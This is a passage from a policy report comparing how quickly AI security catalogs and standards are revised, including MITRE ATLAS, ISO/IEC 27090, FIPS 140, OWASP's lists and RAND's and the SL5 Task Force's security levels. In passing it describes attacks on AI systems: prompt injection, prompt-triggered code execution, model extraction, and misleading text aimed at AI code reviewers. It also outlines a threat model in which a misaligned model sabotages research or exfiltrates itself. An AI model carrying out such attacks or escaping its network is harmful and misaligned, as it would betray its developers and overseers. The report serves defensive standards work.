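The drawback is that a technique becomes Realized only after someone has used it, a victim has noticed and MITRE has learned of it. The rule could therefore miss a lot. In OWASP's data, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. The rule would also be less suited to RAND's highest weight-security levels, which concern institutions that can develop their own attacks. A defense against these institutions can't wait until they have used a method and been caught. A graded standard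 could require protection against Realized techniques at its lower levels and add Demonstrated ones at higher levels.

The labels describe evidence, not severity, so a Realized technique may do less harm than a Feasible one. If a standard tied duties to the labels, a company could face a new duty when MITRE moved a technique from Demonstrated to Realized, even if the catalog had no new entries. Such a standard would therefore need to name a particular edition of the catalog or give companies time to adjust.

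### The OpenClaw report

MITRE can also publish an analysis outside its regular releases. On February 9, 2026, it published an investigation of security incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that can manage its user's email and calendar and check them in for flights. Sundar's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026) announced the investigation the same day, and MITRE's newsletter *February 2026* (2026) describes it as a rapid analysis.

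MITRE's staff matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed how each attack proceeded. They then looked for chokepoints, techniques that attackers relied on and that defenders could therefore block to the greatest effect. According to the reference page *MITRE ATLAS*, the report contains seven new techniques, although some of the page's figures for ATLAS come from a vendor. The report also includes, according to the page, a software flaw with a 2026 registration number. If so, MITRE published the report within about six weeks of the flaw's registration or disclosure.

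Cunningham and Dotter list the first ATLAS "Rapid Response Report", almost certainly the OpenClaw investigation, among the achievements of the Secure AI project and present it as a model for responding to later incidents. A report like this can warn users within weeks without changing any requirement, so it could supplement a slowly revised standard as well as a frequently revised catalog. One report is not enough to show that MITRE can respond this quickly every time.

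### ATT&CK's twice-yearly cycle

ATT&CK, a similar MITRE catalog, moved to a regular release schedule as it matured. MITRE's *Version History* starts with version 1.0 in January 2018. Early releases came irregularly, about three to nine months apart, but since October 2020 MITRE has published a major version every April and October. Minor versions in between correct typos and data but don't usually add content.

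ATT&CK now grows slowly relative to its size. Its part for company networks had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in the April 2026 edition, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, and 227 and 479 in the October edition. That is a net gain of nine entries, or 1.3% of the new total. ATLAS gained 28 entries between September and November 2025, or 20% of its new total. These net figures leave out rewritten entries.

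The rules for admission explain part of the difference. MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only if someone has observed it in a real operation, and rejects proposals that are hypothetical or seen only in a laboratory. ATT&CK is therefore much like ATLAS filtered to show only Realized techniques. ATT&CK also covers AI despite its slower schedule. The October edition added techniques involving AI and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government systems.

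ATT&CK's April 2026 edition changed more than the threat did. MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) advises users on remapping their systems to the new categories, but notes that "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28." In the part of ATT&CK for industrial equipment, MITRE withdrew nine techniques and replaced each with a sub-technique. Default Credentials, for example, became Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials.

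### Whether users can keep up

There is little direct evidence about how users cope with monthly ATLAS releases. Experience with ATT&CK suggests that even two editions a year are hard to keep up with. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense built the ATT&CK Sync tool to help organizations bring new versions into their systems, and MITRE keeps a copy among the ATLAS software.

According to a forum post, *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16*, Palo Alto Networks' support staff told a customer that the company's attack-detection product, Cortex XDR, still followed ATT&CK version 16, from October 2024, and that an update to version 17 was planned. Version 19 was already out when the customer wrote the post. This is one customer's account of one product, but many customers depend on a vendor for such updates and can't adopt a new version before the vendor does.

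Vectra AI's guide shows a similar delay. It mentions the February 2026 update of ATLAS but still lists LLM Plugin Compromise, a name MITRE replaced in September 2025. Its comparison with OWASP uses the numbering of the 2023 list, in which Model Theft is tenth. The guide recommends that companies review their threat models every quarter, which would mean one review for every three monthly ATLAS releases.

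Suppose development takes five months, as with Zenity's first contribution, and adoption takes a year, roughly the minimum delay that the Cortex XDR post implies for version 17. With a release every three months, the evidence behind a user's defenses could be up to 5 + 3 + 12 = 20 months old. Monthly releases would reduce this by two months, to 18, whereas halving the adoption delay would save six months.

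Users don't have to adopt every entry at the same speed, though. A security team can search its logs for signs of a new technique on the day MITRE publishes it, then leave changes to its products and written policies for the next quarterly review.

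## Standards with long cycles: ISO/IEC 27090, FIPS 140 and OWASP's ASVS

ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems, took about four years to write, during which MITRE updated ATLAS more than a dozen times. FIPS 140, the US standard for encryption products, once went almost 18 years without a new edition. OWASP revises its LLM list every year or two, but took six years to replace version 4 of ASVS, its graded standard for ordinary application security. These delays have different causes, only some of which relate to how fast attacks change.

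### How ISO reaches agreement

ISO writes computing standards together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on them as members. Under the rules that took effect on October 5, 2026, a standard normally goes through six stages (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO/IEC 27090 went through the same main stages under the previous rules.

| Stage | Document | What happens | Time for votes or comments |
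|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | National bodies comment until they reach consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
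| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | National bodies vote on the finished text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | None |

For a project with a single committee draft, the votes and comment periods take at least 38 weeks at their normal length. The rules also allow up to 16 weeks to prepare the DIS, 16 to revise it after the vote, 12 to send out the final draft and 6 to publish. The total is 88 weeks, or about 20 months, not counting the time experts need to write the text and settle disagreements.

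ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Objectors must be heard but cannot veto, and the committee's leaders decide whether consensus exists. In the formal votes, a DIS or final draft passes only if two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the national bodies active in the committee) are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only participating members vote, the second condition is harder to meet, since 70% in favor would leave 30% against. Votes against count only if they come with technical reasons.

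Gary Hinson of the consultancy IsecT, a long-time member of the ISO/IEC security committee, explains in IsecT's *27000 & 27017 updates "soon-as"* (2026) why this usually takes about three years. Each round of comments takes six months or more, and six rounds are not unusual.

The new rules make that typical duration a deadline. ISO will cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO (2026) told its committees that the change would bring stronger discipline. In IsecT's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, Hinson expects some standards to be less polished because committees will have less time to work through comments. A country that dislikes a draft could also raise side issues until the project runs out of time.

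ISO has traditionally reviewed each published standard at least every five years, in a process called systematic review. From May 2027, committees will instead give each standard a stability date, before which users can expect it to stay the same. The date can be up to five years away for a first edition, and up to 12 years away each time a committee confirms the standard. Committees can still decide to revise a standard at any time, and can start on the next edition while the current one is at the enquiry stage.

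### What changed while ISO wrote 27090

The committee started work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, and ISO/IEC (2026) published it on October 14, 2026. It describes threats specific to AI systems and ways to detect and mitigate them, for organizations of any size that develop or use AI. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. It gives guidance without security levels, so its content is closer to a threat catalog than to a graded standard.

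The next table compares its progress with events outside the committee. The stage dates come from the catalog entries of ISO/IEC (2024), ISO/IEC (2025) and ISO/IEC (2026), and the DIS date comes from DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025).

| Date | ISO/IEC 27090 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Work begins | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | | OWASP publishes its first LLM list |
| March 2024 | Comments on the committee draft close | |
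| February 2025 | | OWASP publishes its first catalog of agent threats |
| April 2025 | DIS appears | |
| July 2025 | Vote on the DIS closes | |
| September 2025 | | MITRE adds 15 entries, mostly on agents, to ATLAS |
| December 2025 | | OWASP publishes its agentic Top 10 |
| March 2026 | ISO registers the final draft | |
| October 2026 | ISO publishes the standard | |

Comments on the committee draft closed almost a year before OWASP published its first catalog of agent threats. MITRE published its large batch of agent techniques two months after the vote on the DIS. The committee could still make technical changes in response to comments from that vote, but adding a major new subject would have risked another round of voting. ISO doesn't allow technical changes to a final draft during or after the vote on it.

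ISO published the standard 15 months after the DIS vote closed, about as long as OWASP took between the first two editions of its LLM list. The project took 38 to 50 months to get from its start in 2022 to a registered final draft, depending on the month in which the committee began. Under the new deadline, it would have needed the extension and might have missed even that.

In IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, Hinson contrasts a field that changes daily with a standards process that takes three years or more. When the committee started, ChatGPT was about to appear. By the time it finished, security specialists were discussing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software. But Hinson also criticizes the standard for covering accidents, insiders and harm to people outside the organization that owns the system only briefly. The committee chose to concentrate on deliberate attacks,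 and delay can't explain why it gave accidents and insiders so little space, because both were familiar risks in 2022.

### Whether 27090 covers agents

The published ISO/IEC 27090 standard covers prompt injection, the main way to hijack an agent, but it probably has little or nothing specifically about agents. IsecT's summary of its threats, clauses and annexes doesn't mention agents. The official scope doesn't exclude them, since it covers threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle.

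Cowper (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090* that the standard's final draft left out attacks on sequences of agent actions. In a replay attack, for example, someone resubmits a valid earlier step. If that step was an approved payment, the agent might pay twice. Cowper also found no requirement for signed records that would reveal whether someone had altered an agent's history.

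Cowper's company sells a product for each gap Cowper identifies, which is a reason to be cautious. It is also unclear which text Cowper read, because the brief is dated May 21, 2026, while DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) dates the final draft to June. Replay attacks are an old problem in network security, so a company that followed ordinary security standards might already prevent some of them. ISO expects users of 27090 to keep those protections in place.

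The committee could start an amendment or a second edition now to add agents. A Technical Specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development, would be quicker because it can go from a working draft to an eight-week vote without the enquiry stage. A Publicly Available Specification, intended for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority but expires after at most six years. How long ISO takes therefore depends partly on which kind of document a committee chooses.

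### The criticism of ISO and the case for consensus

Hinson's most detailed criticism, in IsecT's *Losing faith in ISO27k*, concerns ISO/IEC 27002, a general catalog of 93 security controls last revised in 2022. Hinson expects the committee to settle most of the next edition's technical content within about a year, then spend several more years negotiating the wording. During that time, editors would increasingly reject new technical suggestions as out of scope, since each could add to the delay. If the edition appears in 2029 or 2030, it may leave out anything that happened after mid-2027 and so be two or three years out of date when published. More frequent reviews would not fix this, because the delay comes from development time.

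In 2012, the blog post *ISO27k standards development* already warned that ISO's process might be too slow for cloud computing and for employees using their own devices at work. It also credited standards with bringing stability, which is a large part of the case for slow consensus.

Hinson accepts much of that case. IsecT's *Standard tensions* (2025) points out that an ISO standard has to be precise enough for specialists, clear enough for managers and easy to translate. Assessors in different countries also need to reach consistent results from the same text. A vague sentence could do more harm in a standard than in a threat catalog, because it could let one company pass while another fails for doing the same thing.

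The process also gives the standard more authority. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives international standards a special status, and its principles for developing them include openness, impartiality and consensus. A list that a few experts wrote in a month could be more up to date, but governments would have less reason to treat it as a common rule.

Mistakes in a standard can also be harmful. Hinson's example is WEP, an early method of encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. Its weaknesses were in the standard itself, so every product that followed it correctly was vulnerable. Careful review is supposed to catch such errors, but it didn't catch them in WEP, which IEEE had also developed through a committee process.

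Hinson thinks better collaboration might cut ISO's development time by about a third, which would still leave it at around two years. Hinson would rather separate the stable parts of security from the fast-changing ones. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard companies use to certify their security management, would keep the rules on objectives and oversight by senior managers. Smaller standards would contain the technical controls, so a committee could update one standard without reopening the others.

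This is an argument for dividing standards by speed, but not for separating weights from applications. Both need stable rules about who is responsible for security, as well as technical controls that change, so Hinson's division would split the standards for each.

### FIPS 140 and its separate lists of algorithms

The US standards agency NIST publishes FIPS 140, which sets requirements for cryptographic modules. A module is hardware or software, such as a chip or a software library, that encrypts data and protects the keys. US federal agencies must use certified modules when they encrypt sensitive information. The SL5 draft for AI companies also uses FIPS 140.

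FIPS 140 grades cryptographic modules at four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but little physical protection. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the case. At Level 3, the module must also detect certain kinds of intrusion and erase its keys in response. Level 4 requires protection from physical attack on all sides and from abnormal temperatures and voltages.

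NIST issued the first edition of FIPS 140 in January 1994, the second (FIPS 140-2) in May 2001 and the third (FIPS 140-3) in March 2019. The gap of almost 18 years before the third edition is poor evidence that the subject was stable, because the edition was in development for about 14 of those years. NIST announced the work in 2005 and released drafts in 2007 and 2009, but in the end it based the edition on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, instead of finishing its own text.

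FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, but NIST set September 21, 2026, as the last active day for FIPS 140-2 certificates, giving the two editions an overlap of seven years. Manufacturers needed much of this time to adapt their products, have an accredited laboratory test them and wait for government reviewers to issue a certificate. Even after the older certificates move to a historical list, agencies can decide to keep those modules in existing systems.

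In the last months of the overlap, an agency could buy a product with an active certificate under a 25-year-old standard. The product's encryption could be much newer, because NIST lists approved algorithms in separate documents. NIST published the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most common method of encrypting data, in November 2001, six months after FIPS 140-2, and added it to an annex of FIPS 140-2 without writing a new edition. It withdrew the older DES standard in 2005.

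The lists for FIPS 140-3 are in two special publications, SP 800-140C and SP 800-140D, which NIST first published in 2020 and had revised twice by 2023. These change faster than the standard partly because NIST can issue special publications itself, while a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) needs the approval of the US Secretary of Commerce.

AI application security could adopt only part of this arrangement. An approved algorithm is an exact mathematical procedure, so a laboratory can test a module by comparing its output with known answers. A filter against prompt injection has no complete set of right answers, and CAISI's experiment showed that new wording can defeat an agent that resisted earlier attacks. A list of approved filters would therefore be weaker evidence of future security than a list of approved algorithms. The arrangement would work better for a list of attacks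 that testers must try, because NIST or another body could add to it without changing the levels.

### ASVS, AISVS and the effect of document type

OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) has three levels, ranging from basic requirements to requirements for applications where a breach would do the most harm. OWASP released version 4.0 in March 2019 and version 5.0 in May 2025, with only small updates to version 4 in between.

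The new version was close to a complete rewrite. By OWASP's count, only 11 of the 286 requirements in the last update of version 4 survived unchanged, and another 15 had minor corrections to their wording. OWASP revised, merged or dropped the rest:

(286 − 11 − 15) / 286 = 91%

Much of this was reorganization. OWASP removed duplicates and combined overlapping requirements, so the figure overstates how much the attacks had changed. The six-year wait is also more likely due to volunteers doing a rewrite this large than to any rule about how often OWASP may publish.

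The AI counterpart to ASVS, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), uses the same three-level format. In 2025 it was still a draft that volunteers were writing in public on GitHub. The draft covered training data, the supply chain and infrastructure as well as agents, so OWASP was not planning a separate graded standard for agents. The project is too young to have a meaningful revision interval.

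OWASP's older documents allow a better comparison, because OWASP has long published both a Top 10 and a graded standard for web applications. The table shows the average gap between main editions, based on their publication years.

| OWASP document | Type | Main editions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Top 10, early editions | Threat catalog | 2003, 2004, 2007 | 2 years |
| Web Top 10, later editions | Threat catalog | 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 | 3.75 years |
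| ASVS | Graded standard | 2009, 2014, 2015, 2019, 2025 | 4 years |
| LLM Top 10 | Threat catalog | 2023, 2024, 2026 | 1.5 years |

Since 2010, OWASP has revised its web catalog almost as slowly, on average, as its graded standard, the ASVS, although the gaps between ASVS editions ranged from one year to six. If the type of document largely determined the speed of revision, the web catalog should have changed much faster.

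The LLM list changes faster than both, perhaps partly because its subject is new. The web Top 10 also changed more often in its early years, and MITRE's ATT&CK changed less often as it matured, so the LLM list could slow down too, even if attackers keep inventing new techniques.

The publisher's procedure also greatly affects how long a document takes. ISO/IEC 27090 covers many of the same threats as OWASP's LLM list and sets no security levels, yet ISO spent four years on its first edition. Document type has a clearer effect at NIST, where an algorithm list can change without the approval that a new FIPS needs. AISVS will eventually give more direct evidence of whether grading slows revision. If OWASP revises it every year or two, like the LLM list, a graded standard for AI applications can keep pace with a catalog. If revisions take four to six years, like recent versions of ASVS, the graded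 format is probably part of the reason.

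## RAND's security levels for model weights and the SL5 standard

RAND has published only one edition of its weight-security levels, so their revision interval can't be measured, as with OWASP's AISVS. But RAND (2024) defines each level separately from the measures for reaching it, and the measures are likely to go out of date much sooner than the definitions. In 2026, the SL5 standard, a draft by another group, widened the highest level to protect more than weights, and RAND's report on algorithmic insights added a second set of levels.

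### Five classes of attacker

RAND divided attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and access available for a single operation. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. The table summarizes the classes as RAND reprinted them in July 2026.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
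| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but valuable access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications |
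| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company can reach a level and still lose its weights. RAND expects a system at SL4, for example, to stop most standard state operations, not all of them. If a company stopped 95% of such operations and faced ten, the chance that at least one would succeed is

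1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

assuming that each has an independent chance.

The definitions name no techniques, so new techniques don't affect them, but progress in AI could still change which level a company needs. RAND classifies an operation by its capability and uses labels such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as examples. If AI tools let five criminals do work that used to take 100 specialists with state support, their operation would belong in the fourth class. More companies would then need SL4, even though its definition would stay the same.

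### How RAND chose the measures

RAND calls the list of measures for each level a benchmark. To write the benchmarks, its researchers interviewed 32 experts and searched the literature for ways to reach and copy weights. They kept an attack vector if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The resulting 38 vectors fall into nine categories and range from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins. Only five are in the category for AI-specific attacks.

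The experts then rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with ordinary security. RAND generally placed a defense in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the vector it addressed. It also adjusted these placements after further discussion with the experts, for example to provide a backup if one defense failed.

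These ratings can go out of date. Eight vectors scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for state attackers, so defenses against them belong in SL4 or SL5. If criminal groups learned one of these methods, its score for the third class would rise and defenses against it would have to move down to SL3. RAND would then need to revise the SL3 benchmark but not the definition of SL3.

The next table shows a small selection of the measures. Each level also includes those of the levels below it.

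| Level | Storage of weights | Defenses at the model's interface | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Inside the company, encrypted where practical | – | – |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | Training against hostile inputs; a secret text placed before each user's prompt | – |
| SL3 | Centralized, on dedicated devices | Detection of hostile inputs; a limit on queries per account | 2 |
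| SL4 | Isolated, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Detection of suspicious outputs; reconstruction of outputs | 4 |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, except in production use | The same response time for every query | 8 |

The interface defenses will probably become outdated fastest. Most experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, and RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific defenses "to change rapidly over the coming years". A rule to store weights only on servers depends much less on which attacks are new.

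Better evidence about existing attacks could also change the benchmarks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expects them to need corrections.

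### Attacks through a model's interface

RAND left much of application security out of its 2024 report, including misuse of a legitimate interface, poisoned training data, and prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution. It considered the last two less likely to be part of a weight theft. It focused on weights because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research, and because they are easier to protect than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. RAND did not argue that application threats change too fast to include.

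Three of the 38 vectors nevertheless involve sending prompts to a model. In one of them, prompt-triggered code execution, the attacker writes a prompt that makes the model run harmful code. One of RAND's examples is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn questions into Python code. An attacker used this method to access the application's environment variables, settings that often include secret keys.

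Model extraction means working out a model's weights from a large number of its answers. Researchers had already recovered one part of the weights of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts' opinions on extracting a whole model this way ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The third vector, model distillation, is the cloning attack that OWASP lists under Unbounded Consumption.

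RAND therefore separates attacks by what they achieve, so the same technique can be inside or outside its scope. A hidden instruction is in scope if it makes an agent run code on a server connected to the weights, but not if it makes an email assistant forward a login code. Anyone who maintains the weight security levels still has to follow developments in prompt injection, at least for models that can run code. This matters more than it did in 2024 because agents now routinely run code.

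RAND also points out that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organization set its own requirements. Narrower standards such as FIPS 140-3 can be more concrete because the systems they cover have more in common. That is a good argument for a separate standard for model weights, but it doesn't depend on how fast attacks on applications change.

### Two years without a new edition

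RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final version in 2024. It has revised the final version only once, in June 2024, to add acknowledgments, correct formatting and add to the appendix on attack vectors. In July 2026 RAND renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", but kept the definitions and reused the measures. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, also reuses RAND's table of attack vectors.

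RAND's benchmarks may be out of date even though there is no second edition. RAND included confidential computing in SL4 "when available". This technology protects data from the rest of a computer while a chip is processing it, and RAND considered it not ready for production use in mid-2024. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues could identify specific gaps in commercial products. Memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depended on the computer's main processor, and commercial suppliers did not design such protections to withstand physical attacks. A revised benchmark could specify which of these gaps a company has to close.

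### The SL5 draft and its isolated network

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, was founded in March 2025 and published version 0.1 of its standard a year later. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. The standard is an overlay, a document that adapts controls from a larger catalog, in this case NIST SP 800-53.

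Thiergart and colleagues updated the web edition on June 4, 2026. It has 43 controls in 10 families, the same number as the March text, and *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still lists the version as 0.1. SL5 will require more than these 43 controls, because later versions will add most of the controls in existing government standards for highly sensitive systems.

The Task Force's draft is designed to stop attackers in RAND's fifth class, who have about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. But it covers more assets than RAND's 2024 report, including research software, the data that enters models and their outputs. It is also meant to prevent sabotage and loss of service as well as theft. "SL5" therefore has two meanings, and a company could meet RAND's definition for weights without meeting the Task Force's standard.

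The standard is designed around a network with no connection to the outside world. The network can span several sites through encrypted links, each protected by two encryption devices from different suppliers. It contains Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. These machines run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write or edit code on them interactively. Research experiments that an AI model designs and runs take place elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges.

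Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft sets no figure, so the following numbers are invented. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second, copying them would take

2,000,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds, or about 231 days

The same connection could carry roughly 17,000 English words per second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers.

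This limit works however the attacker got in, so a new hacking technique doesn't weaken it. It would become less useful if weights got much smaller or the company needed far more output, and Thiergart and colleagues require other controls in that case. It can't stop someone from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation. It may also be a heavy burden on the company, because large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

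### Starting with the slowest measures

The long-lead requirements in version 0.1 cover buildings, hardware and staff. The building rules come from US intelligence standards for rooms that hold secret information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio emissions and pairs of interlocking doors at the entrances.

AI chips must be able to keep the host computer out of their memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. For staff vetting, the draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Private background checks may not be enough against a hostile state, so companies might also need government help, which could require new legal powers.

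The Task Force's target of readiness by 2028 or 2029 leaves little time for construction. If a secure building took three years to build, a company that wanted to use it by the end of 2029 would have to start by the end of 2026. A company that waited for a complete standard before starting could miss that date.

RAND gave similar advice in 2024, recommending that companies normally finish one level before investing in the next. But it said companies that must reach several levels within a few years may have to start immediately on higher-level measures that take a long time to implement.

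Starting early also has a drawback, because a company that builds now may have to guess at requirements that are still open. The draft doesn't settle whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much shielding the racks need. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* also lists whether suitable AI chips will be available in time. The best schedule for these requirements would be quick revisions until the main questions are settled, then a long period of stability.

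Prototypes could help settle them, and mistakes in a prototype are much cheaper to fix than mistakes in a finished building. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors, reports that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies.

Once these questions are settled, the building rules could last a long time. The draft uses a 1992 document for protection against electronic emissions and a 2010 directive for secure facilities. The basic ways of blocking radio signals and controlling doors change slowly, so the age of these documents is not a serious problem in itself. But Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated version of the 2010 directive and additions for AI data centers.

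### Malicious data on an isolated network

An isolated network still needs data from outside, such as training material and software, and an attacker can hide instructions in that data. The draft therefore treats hostile text and images much like computer viruses. All outside data must first go to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors look for poisoned training data, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards). Staff review some or all of what the detectors flag.

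Five of the 43 controls (about 12%) deal mainly with this kind of content. They cover some of the same attacks as OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS. One example in the draft is text in code that misleads an AI system checking the code for security flaws. Such an attack might not steal anything itself, but it could leave a weakness that someone else uses to reach the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection remains an open research problem and that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They cite two surveys from 2018, so the problem is not new, even if the wording of attacks changes quickly. The human review requirement covers only material that the detectors flag or can't process properly. If an attacker sent 1,000 malicious documents and the detectors caught 99% of them, about ten could enter the network without anyone reading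 them.

The staging area is a physical part of the site and may stay the same for years, but a company can replace its detectors whenever better ones appear. The draft requires companies to keep samples of attacks and use them to improve detection. They must also record which version of a detector screened each piece of data, so they can recheck old data with a much better one. Companies can do all of this without a new edition of the standard.

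This is evidence against the view that attacks on AI inputs change too fast for a weight-security standard to address, but it doesn't show that the standard can keep those attacks out. The draft handles the fast-changing part partly by letting companies choose their own detection thresholds, so an auditor could confirm that screening takes place without learning whether it would stop a capable attacker.

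The draft gives less attention to misaligned AI. It treats the possibility that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a form of insider threat, but leaves specific measures to future versions. The June edition of the SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* still left them to future versions. Thiergart and colleagues expect many defenses against states to help against misaligned AI too. For example, the limit on outgoing data applies to a model as well as to a spy, and shielded racks could stop a model from signaling through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. These defenses would do less against a model that used its legitimate access to sabotage research.

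### No public products on the network

The NIST control on network boundaries requires organizations to separate any parts of a system that the public can reach. The SL5 draft marks that requirement as not applicable because its network has no such parts. A public chatbot, or an agent that handles customers' email, therefore couldn't run on that network.

Thiergart and colleagues have a different main use in mind, at an AI company close to automating its own research. They expect the value of the best models at that stage to come increasingly from internal research rather than from serving customers. The company decides which models need SL5 protection, so it could sell access to a less sensitive model from another system. To offer a protected model online, it would need a design that the draft doesn't provide.

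RAND's 2024 report considered five settings in which a company might use model weights, including a public interface and a copy running at another organization. It found that supporting production models at SL5 would require more research and development, and it suggested specialized hardware that would protect the weights while letting models answer queries.

There is a practical reason to handle customer-facing applications separately at SL5, the highest level, because the SL5 network has no customers. The reason is weaker at SL2 to SL4, where weights can sit behind a public interface. A company at those levels has to protect the weights and the interface together, however quickly attacks on each change.

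### A second set of levels for algorithmic insights

RAND published its insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, on July 20, 2026. They use the same five classes of attacker as the levels for model weights, but RAND kept the two sets separate so that a company can protect its weights and its research methods to different degrees. For example, a company might aim for WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights.

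Each insight level includes all the measures of the corresponding weight level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. A company therefore can't reach ISL4 while leaving its weights at WSL2, although it can reach WSL4 without completing ISL4.

The lists of attack vectors overlap heavily. By a comparison of their names, about 30 of the 38 weight vectors reappear among the 44 for insights, and 14 are new. The two lists together have 52 distinct vectors, so the share that appears on only one of them is

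(8 + 14) / 52 = 42%

RAND itself counts only six as new and specific to insights, because it sees several of the others as variants of older ones. Either way, most of the difference comes from protecting insights instead of weights, not from two years of new attacks. For example, reading a screen over someone's shoulder is an old technique, but it is far more useful for stealing an idea than for copying terabytes of weights.

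The defenses differ for the same reason. The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this means informally limiting sensitive research to the teams that need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments, ISL4 adds cryptographic separation between them, and ISL5 bars staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. ISL5 also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, because researchers carry insights in their heads.

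ISL4 also addresses application threats. It bans AI coding assistants that don't run locally, because an internal assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might reveal restricted methods to an employee who isn't cleared to see them.

Publishing a separate module let RAND add a new subject without revising the 2024 definitions. The insight levels still partly depend on the 2024 benchmark because they include its weight measures, so an outdated measure there would weaken both sets of levels. The process was also not especially fast, as RAND held its main expert workshop in May 2025, about 14 months before publication.

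## NIST SP 800-53 and its separate overlays for AI systems

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalog of security and privacy safeguards that US federal agencies have to follow and many companies use voluntarily. The SL5 draft is an overlay based on it, and since 2025 NIST has been working on its own overlays for AI applications, agents and developers. The overlays could share the catalog's vocabulary while being revised at different speeds, which would weaken the case for unconnected standards.

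### Controls, baselines and overlays

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists hundreds of safeguards, called controls, in 20 families, such as access control and incident response. Each control has a short requirement and a longer discussion of how to apply it. Some controls have parameters, which are blanks that each organization fills in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Many also have enhancements, which add to the basic requirement. For example, SC-07 covers network boundaries, and its enhancement SC-07(10) covers preventing data theft.

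No organization needs every control, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides three starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Lubell explains that the worst possible consequence determines the choice, so a system that contains nothing secret still needs the high baseline if losing access to it would be disastrous. RAND's levels depend instead on the attacker's strength.

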